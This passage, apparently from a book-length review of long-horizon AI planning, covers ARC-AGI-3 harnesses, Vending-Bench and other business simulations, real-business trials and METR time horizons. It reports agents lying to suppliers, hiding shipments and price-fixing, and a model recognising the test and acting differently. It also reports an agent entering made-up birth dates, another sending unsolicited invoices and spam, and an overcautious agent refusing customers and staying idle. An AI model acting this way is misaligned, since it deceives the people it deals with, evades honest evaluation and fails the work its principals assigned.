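
The Sokoban figure is the largest partly because the game makes distant predictions easier. Nothing moves unless the player moves it, whereas in chess an opponent makes every other move. The 50-step figure comes from a probe, and the interventions did not test whether a move planned 50 steps ahead affects the present one. The table therefore can't show that learning from reward produces longer plans than learning from text. Showing that would require comparing networks of the same design trained on the same task,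 some from reward and others from text.

All three horizons are short compared with the hundreds of steps in an agent's work. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are also not reasoning models. A reasoning model can write its plan in the text it generates, so it has less need to hold the plan in its activations.

Written reasoning is easier to read than activations, but it may not describe what the network computed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Researchers therefore have to test a written plan the same way they test a probe's reading, by changing the plan and checking whether the model's actions change with it.

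## Games whose rules must be discovered by acting

The formal planning problems came with their rules written out, and the Sokoban network learned its game through long training. Someone who opens an unfamiliar puzzle game has neither advantage, but they can press a few keys, see what changes, guess the aim and often play sensibly within minutes. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an AI agent can do the same. The best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released, and by November one had scored 100%. Both the models and the software around them changed in that time, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

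### A game without instructions

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's description of the benchmark, each game is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any square. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so there is no time pressure. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players have to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

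In a game called LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Some markers rotate the symbol and others change its colour. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once, which a player may not find out until they go back to an empty one.

According to the foundation, an agent playing such a game has to explore, build a world model from what it sees, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Most of the tests in earlier sections supplied at least the goal.

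Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first exposure. It bases its statement that people can solve 100% of the games on this test. The 25 public games are easier and serve as a demonstration. Another 55 are *semi-private*, and the foundation uses them to test models that run on their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps a further 55 fully private for a competition. The private games mostly use different mechanisms from the public ones. To show how little a score on the public games can mean, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

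### Counting actions

The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. For each level, the foundation uses the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the baseline, *h*. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%.

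Later levels count for more, with the sixth weighted six times as heavily as the first. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with six levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first four and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those four levels, it scores 12%. An agent can therefore score low because it completed levels slowly or because it failed to complete them.

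Reasoning and running programs don't count as actions, but pressing a key just to see what it does counts as much as a move towards the goal. An experiment is therefore worth making only if it saves more actions than it uses.

A score of 100% is also better than an ordinary player would get, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

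### From 0.5% to 100%

| 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Keeps reasoning, compacts history | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
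| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Keeps reasoning, compacts history | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Probably semi-private | Not stated | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from the spring went wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early. In one game it treated what it saw as a kind of progress timer and spent its opening moves clicking on things to fit that theory. GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. In a game about mirrors it correctly identified the reflection, but it kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi and never built a plan around the reflection.

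In July, OpenAI found another cause in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the history could hold at most 42 pictures.

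OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. The models that went in circles on Wikipedia had a handicap similar to the one OpenAI removed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores come from different sets of games, and Opus 5 earned its score on the harder, semi-private set, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

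ARC Prize then began testing models with two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves, while its *Provider Adapter* preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, both on semi-private games. Testing cost $26,098 with the Standard harness and $18,817 with the adapter. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter, since that record would give a score far above 62.7%.

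ARC Prize's *Results* page has the newest scores, with GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The benchmark can no longer separate the best models. The page doesn't name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter run. The games are probably the semi-private ones, since the foundation has said it will never put public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

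Many other models score far lower. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, although it scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series. ARC-AGI-2 gives the model examples from which to infer a hidden rule. Much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 seems to be that the model has to produce the examples itself by acting.

Practice on similar games may also have contributed to the high scores. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the puzzles' number code for colours without being told it. Models are unlikely to have memorised solutions to the semi-private games, but they may still have trained on similar ones.

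### Writing the game as a program

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the agent writes its theory of the game as a program. The agent starts by trying single actions to see what they do. Its program takes the current picture, an action, and a record of anything the picture doesn't show, such as which refuelling stations are empty. It returns a prediction of the next picture and an updated record.

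The harness then tests the program on the agent's history in the game. On the third level of LS20, one program reproduced 138 of 139 recorded moves. It predicted that the carried key would stay orange on the remaining move, but the key had turned blue because the agent had reached a marker that changes colours. The agent added a rule for the marker, and the harness tested the program on the whole history again in case the new rule had broken an old one. All 139 moves matched.

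A program that passes can serve as a simulator. The agent can search it for a sequence of actions that completes the level, much as a classical planner would, without using moves in the real game. For the LS20 level, the search went through 795 distinct situations and found a 15-move solution. The agent can also search for a way to set up a useful experiment, such as trying an object it doesn't yet understand.

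Finally, the harness carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. While they agree, it doesn't need to call the language model. At the first disagreement, it drops the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the agent, which revises its program. This resembles the LLM-Modulo loop, except that the record of the game replaces the rules an expert would have to write for the critic.

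On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming harness, where it could also keep notes and run code. With Schema, it finished all 183 levels using 57% as many actions as the baseline.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema and tested the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions.

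| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No testing against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search tools | 59.2% |
| Theory in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking while a plan runs | 52.4% |

In these results, knowing how a game works did not ensure good planning. On the fifth level of LS20, the version without search tools began with a program that had passed all 252 checks, but the model then worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version.

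Checking predictions while carrying out a plan mattered most. An agent without these checks assumed, on the second level of LS20, that it could reuse the refuelling stations. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions taken without these checks came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

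### Strong models without a program

A working program that models the game is less important for stronger models. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four agents that differed mainly in what their prompts required. The first kept a description of the game in ordinary text, while the second had to keep a working program. The third also had to simplify its program periodically. The fourth had to do this too, but its program also had to reproduce every recorded observation exactly, and it was given programs to check this. All four could write and run code at any time.

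With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the agent whose program had to reproduce its observations always did best, though sometimes only narrowly. Requiring a program without that condition did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 the agent that only had to keep a program did worse than the text-only agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

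That last result is surprising because Zeng and colleagues found that the same model at the same effort won only 15 of the 25 games in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness. Rodionov's agents also ran in Codex, but they were told to keep a description of the game, and a simple controller restarted failed levels and sent further prompts when the agent was stuck. Those additions may have caused most of the difference, although the studies may also differ in other ways, and Rodionov ran each combination only once per game.

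Other successful systems don't rely on a program of the game either. *VISTA* (2026) has the model look at the pictures directly and gives it a visual memory. NVIDIA adopted the same approach for AVO, its system for long tasks. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra, without a harness that required it to write a formal model, described the games' mechanisms as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Strong models may now do on their own some of what Schema makes weaker models do.

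None of these systems changes the model's weights during play. The agent keeps what it learns about a game in its context and files, and Rodionov's agents did not carry their own files from one game to the next. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested methods for carrying lessons over to later tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, these methods saved at most a little effort when a game was repeated, and none on new games.

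Within one long run, files can preserve what an agent has learned. Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema with GPT-6 Astra on MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms in which the player collects gems. After about 2,600 actions, the agent learned that a player on ice slides until something stops them. Roughly 25,000 actions later, its history had been compacted at least 20 times, but the rule was still in the program. The agent used it to plan a 38-move route through an ice maze it had not seen before, and every move went as predicted.

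### Does the score belong to the model?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores prompted a dispute about what the benchmark had measured. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun, and that ARC Prize declined to make that claim. It also notes that widespread coverage, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

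One reading is that the model could play the games all along, but the Standard harness took away its memory. The adapter restores that memory without supplying information about the games, a search program or checks on the model's theory. A person who forgot every thought between moves, except for what they had written down, would probably play badly too. François Chollet, who created the ARC series, accepted much of this argument in July. The Decoder reports that he considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, and are clearly reported along with their costs.

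The score can also be read as a measure of the whole system, including the harness. In March, the foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. A Duke University team's harness, built with a few public games in mind, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% on the public games for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on them with the official harness. The developers of that system had designed a method for playing such games, so the score depends on their work as well as on the model.

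Schema belongs with these systems, since it supplies the method of testing and searching. The first reading fits Astra better, because its adapter is general and the semi-private games were new to it. But memory can't fully explain Astra's success, because GPT-5.6 Sol had both settings too and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. The later model must also have been much better at using what it remembered.

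It is also uncertain which part of the memory matters. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If that setting switches off private reasoning entirely, there was none to preserve, and a usable record of moves and results must account for most of the gain. The Standard score is still useful to anyone planning to run Astra in software that keeps only short notes, where results close to 99.9% are unlikely.

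Some of the early failures may have had little to do with memory or planning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of games in which players discover hidden rules by typing characters, imitated five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five imitations, although it had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. The imitations were not exact, because some of the original puzzles depend on space, and the public games are easier than the semi-private ones. Still, difficulty reading a grid of 4,096 squares may explain much of the model's low score.

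### What small, repeatable games leave out

In ARC-AGI-3, the same moves from the same starting point produce the same result. Schema's test depends on this, because a single wrong prediction counts as proof that the program needs revision. The test would not work for the bridge in the delivery problem, which is closed on about three mornings in ten. A program that always predicted an open bridge would fail the test, but no other fixed prediction would be right more often. The agent would instead have to learn the probability that the bridge is closed, and it would need many mornings to distinguish 0.3 from 0.2.

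The games also make experiments safe. A player can undo a move or restart a level, and a bad guess loses only part of the score. An agent that handles refunds can't press an unfamiliar button just to find out what it does. It would have to judge beforehand which experiments were harmless, which the benchmark doesn't test. The game doesn't change while the agent thinks, so the agent can take as long as it likes over each move.

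Even completing a level doesn't prove that the agent has understood the rule. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of a smaller Qwen model on the public games, notes that success can be consistent with several explanations. An agent that completes a level without returning to a refuelling station has no evidence about whether stations can be used twice. Rodionov points out that a program that matches the whole history may likewise be wrong about situations that have not yet arisen.

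People usually finish or abandon one of these games within about ten minutes. MazeBench is much longer. GPT-6 Astra with Schema collected 33 of its 100 gems in 36 hours, slightly more than the median of 29 among the 50 best human players. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, compared AI agents with 64 people who thought aloud as they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Since the best agents have little room left to improve on those games, the researchers recommend new ones in which familiar assumptions are wrong, evidence builds up slowly, and players have to set subgoals and recover from mistakes.

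## Long-running work in simulated and real settings

Running even a small shop involves months of decisions. Most are easy on their own, but the effects of a bad one may not appear for weeks. Researchers have tested models on this kind of work in simulated businesses, where months pass in a few hours, and more recently with real money and customers.

### A vending machine and a late delivery

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It found wholesalers on the web, emailed them orders and told a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety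 on offer. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and stock across five runs. One person who played for five hours ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went wrong.

The trouble usually began when the agent misunderstood a delivery time. It ordered its assistant to stock the machine on the morning of the date given in a wholesaler's email, but the goods were due later that day, so the assistant reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its worst run, Sonnet instead concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided that a supplier had taken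 its money without sending the goods, and emailed daily demands for a refund, with deadlines that shrank to one second. In one run, o3-mini wrote that it was moving on to the next day, but went about 1,300 messages without issuing the command.

The agents failed in these runs because they kept relying on one false belief, which they could have corrected by checking the inventory again. The task did not get harder during the runs.

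Filling the context window was probably not the main reason models stopped selling, though the evidence is a small sample of nine averages. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's sales stopped with the average day on which its 30,000-token context window filled up. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.167. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context window. What a harness preserves can still matter a great deal, as it did in ARC-AGI-3.

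### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. Deliveries may be late, a reliable supplier may close, and customers may demand refunds. The agent therefore needs to prepare alternatives before it knows which ones it will use. It also gets better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

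| Model | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These scores date from September and November 2026. The top-scoring models now largely avoid the breakdowns of 2025 and use their tools at a steady rate all year. They also find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. But staying coherent for a year is evidently not enough to run the machine well, since Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly four times the best score.

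*AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) offers a firmer comparison. Its agents manage 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, and each visit to a machine costs money. The researchers also wrote a conventional program that refills the machines every week and sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, balancing the cost of lost sales against storage and spoilage. Starting from 40,000 yuan, the program finished with about 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three runs and averaged 309,000. The other four models, several of them cheaper, averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs matched the program.

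Those agents made money, but they showed little sign of learning to run the business better. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in the fifth month than in the first, though Shi and colleagues caution that conditions had also changed. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when the warehouse held only three. It corrected that day's order after the error message, but its policy did not change, and it made the same impossible requests on day 168.

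### Rivals, suppliers and a suspicious player

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can undercut one another or trade. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games between those three models. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. All three made less than they did alone. Grok had made about $1,300 more than Opus in solo play but made slightly less than Opus in the Arena, although four games are too few to rank two models so close together.

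All three also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. Its own supplier had refused that price, but the new one matched it. In another run, Opus multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its purchase history. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments as a policy. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

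Under the instructions, only the agent's bank balance counts, so a lie that lowers a price raises the score. But an agent can do well without deception. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, earned more than any of the three. Models from the same company also behave differently. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time.

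新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, reports a different problem with Claude Fable 5.2, which recognised the test. The model recalled from the original paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier closed, and took customers' complaints for test questions. The benchmark does include both on purpose, so Fable was partly right.

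The suspicion made Fable cautious, and it placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It finished twelfth, though Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. The model also had trouble keeping track of things. The score reflects both Fable's business skill and its guesses about the people testing it, and nobody can tell from the balance alone how much each contributed.

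### When the bill comes later

In Vending-Bench, an agent that sets a price too high sees sales fall the next day. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that mistakes take longer to show. The agent runs a simulated start-up for a year with $200,000 and a fixed staff, choosing contracts, assigning employees and paying wages. Each completed contract raises the pay of the employees who worked on it and builds trust with the client. That trust can cut the work needed on the client's later contracts by up to half.

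About a third of clients are dishonest. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts, the amount of work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. Missing the deadline costs the company 35% of the fee and lowers its reputation. The simulator never labels these clients, so the agent has to notice which ones keep causing failures. It sees only its last 20 turns, so it may accept the same bad offer again unless it writes the client's name in its notes.

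Only five of the 12 models made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. These three were ahead within about 60 days. They concentrated on one or two clients early, so each success made the next contract quicker. The weaker models spread their work across more clients, never earned much trust, and didn't make enough to keep up with their growing wage bills. In this setting, an early choice can matter more than hundreds of later ones, though the agent can barely see its benefit when making it.

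Half of the models accepted contracts from dishonest clients more often than if they had chosen at random. A greedy policy would do the same, because those offers look good at the moment of choosing. Failure to detect such clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. In about two-thirds of runs, the agent kept no list of clients to avoid in its notes.

He and colleagues found that the use of notes predicted success better than anything else they measured. A model that is better at business may also take better notes, so this doesn't prove that more note-taking would help weaker models. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and each ran only three times.

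### Fifteen real businesses

In all these simulations, the customers already exist, whereas a real business has to find them. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, gives the results of 15 businesses that three leading models invented and ran on the open internet. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) sets out the rules. Each model started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. They could not contact strangers to make sales. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

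After 77 hours, every business had lost money.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $18, $254 | $95, $503 | $130, $311 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, so Astra came first even though it sold nothing. Astra had calculated that doing nothing would give the best financial result, and it spent only $65 per business on advertising. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra's conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay.

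Fable, which was timid with simulated suppliers, made nearly all the sales. Its customers mostly bought energy-code reports for building permits and same-day funeral programmes. The funeral business brought in the most money, $338 from two sales, but also made the largest loss. Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the others passed to a human. But it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have.

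All 12 sales came through Google's advertising. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's adverts led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at 1.7% imply about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales, worth $1,640 at the same average price. Fable's five businesses had spent roughly $1,710, so they would probably have made a small loss even at an ordinary conversion rate. Their pricing or advertising was therefore a problem, as well as their failure to persuade more visitors to buy.

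### Two trials with fewer rules

The company Bottleneck Labs gave its agents more freedom. In the trial described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours, $350 and an existing iPhone app with 61 users. It made sensible changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Bot detectors blocked it from some sites, and faulty log-ins prevented it from buying adverts. Late in the trial it paid $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app. It also changed the price six times in 12 hours, ending at zero. The app gained five users but no new revenue.

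The second trial, in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They earned nothing from customers. Together they sent 2,797 emails, many of them unwanted. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it began sending strangers invoices for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would deliver those. The invoices totalled $12,350 by the time the researchers stopped the run and cancelled them. Almost every model chose to stay inactive for most of the 72 hours, one for over 40 hours in a row.

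The zero revenue is weak evidence about whether anyone would have bought the agents' products, because only 11 genuine visitors reached the seven businesses. Even if 4% of visitors normally bought something, 11 visitors would produce no sales about 64% of the time. The agents failed mainly at attracting visitors. The spam and the invoices are more informative, because they show what several models did when their first plan stopped working.

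### What 77 hours can't settle

These trials were too short to measure the most important skill in running a business, which is improving it with experience. A new company pays for its website and first adverts before it earns anything, and it learns from those adverts which customers to look for. That spending might be a good investment with a year left, but 77 hours leaves little time to earn the money back. Doing almost nothing, as Astra did, was therefore close to the best policy for the test, though it would be hopeless for a real company.

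The numbers are also very small. At Fable's conversion rate, a business that received 60 clicks would have more than a one-in-three chance of making no sales. One business accounts for half of Fable's total loss, so a single different idea could have changed its average substantially. The ban on contacting strangers and the 24-hour limit ruled out many ordinary businesses, and the run took place during the Christmas season. No people attempted the task under the same rules, and many would probably have lost money in three days too.

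Short trials can also make an agent look better than it is. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm two weeks after an AI agent called Mona took charge of it. A new café attracts curious visitors, especially if its manager is an AI, so two good weeks are weak evidence of how it will do in its second year.

### Hours of skilled work

Results in software look very different. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises them with a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR finds it by timing people on a set of tasks and giving the same tasks to the model. The time horizon measures the size of a job, not the delay between a decision and its result.

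Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, though the model may finish much sooner. The tasks are mostly software problems with answers that METR can check.

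Estimates of the longest horizons are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and it had estimated how long a person would need for many of them. The newer figures use a harder set of tasks.

The person who tried the first Vending-Bench got through 67 simulated days in five hours. At that pace, the simulated year in the second version would take a person about 27 hours. That version is more complicated, so it might take longer, but the task's length alone doesn't explain why the best models are still so far from a good result on it.

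Models do worse when the answer is a matter of judgement, even on research tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. It also reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

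OpenAI measures its agents on the work its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, unaided, 46% of tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

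Taken at face value, these figures suggest that OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks a few hours long, far short of 27 hours. But the two measures aren't directly comparable. METR's tasks come with a clear description and a way to check the result, while a researcher's request may depend on unwritten knowledge about a large system. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and may hand over harder work as the agents improve. An earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration* (2026), said that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

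### Why software and commerce come apart

Adverts give an agent a much weaker signal than software tests, which often run in seconds and show which part of the code failed. If one web page turns 1.7% of clicks into sales and another turns 4% into sales, an agent would need about 800 clicks on each before a standard statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fable had about 650 clicks across all five of its businesses, so it couldn't have learned much from them, however well it reasoned.

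Software work is also easier to undo. An agent can restore the previous version of a file, and it can test dangerous changes on a copy first. It cannot unsend 2,797 emails, and customers who have seen the app's price fall to zero will be less willing to pay the next day. Some software actions, such as deleting a live database, are irreversible too, but tests seldom include them.

The agent also has to deal with other people, who respond to what it does and, unlike a compiler, may try to talk it into things. One of the job seekers whom Grok 4.5 emailed in the second Bottleneck trial started a public thread to complain about it. In a shop that Anthropic set up in its San Francisco office in 2025, employees goaded the Claude model in charge into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

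These differences usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most, but a few tests partly separate them. METR's judgement tasks have no customers or irreversible steps, yet models still do poorly, which suggests that unclear feedback is a problem. YC-Bench also has no real people, and the same actions always lead to the same results, yet most models lost money when the consequences came late. Models in the Arena had to deal with other agents that react, but they received daily sales figures and made thousands of dollars. Slow or unclear feedback therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the presence of others, at least when those others are simulated. This comparison is rough because the tests used different models and tasks, and none varied the delay alone.

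## How programs learn strategy from the results of their own play

A game of Go ends after a few hundred moves with a clear winner, and a computer can start another immediately. Programs that learned from these results became stronger than the best human players. The agents running shops and start-ups are far from outperforming the best humans at that work. The methods below suit games in which both players see the whole position. Games with hidden cards or more than two players need other methods.

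Even a clear win after 200 moves doesn't show which moves were good. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called *credit assignment*.

### Correcting one estimate with the next

*Temporal-difference learning* adjusts a value function after every step instead of waiting for the end. When the learner goes from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, it makes this change:

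V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of the total future reward from state s. The sum r + γV(s′) estimates the same quantity one step later, after the program has observed the reward r and the next state s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the two estimates, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to correct. A discount factor γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less, while a γ of 1 applies no discount.

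Suppose the van driver who always phones about the bridge starts by guessing that being at the depot is worth −50 minutes. The call takes 2 minutes, so r is −2. The driver learns that the bridge is open, a state worth −40. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the later estimate is −42, the bracket is 8, and the new value is −49.2. The next morning the bridge is closed, a state worth −55, so the later estimate is −57 and the value falls to −49.98. Over many mornings the later estimates average −46.5, and the value settles near there. The driver doesn't need to know the probability of a closure, and makes each correction before leaving the depot.

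In most board games, every reward before the last move is zero, so a program first learns from the final position. It updates its estimate of that position's value, then its estimate for the position before it when a later game passes through, and so on backwards. This would take far too long if the program stored a separate value for every position. A neural network speeds it up because changing its weights for one position also changes its estimates for similar ones.

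Gerald Tesauro at IBM used this method in the early 1990s for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. Its network took a description of the board and estimated the probability of each possible result. The program played both sides (*self-play*) and chose the moves that led to the positions with the best estimates. After each turn, it adjusted the network to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the network to bring the last estimate closer to the actual result. The dice probably helped by pushing games into positions that the program would not have chosen.

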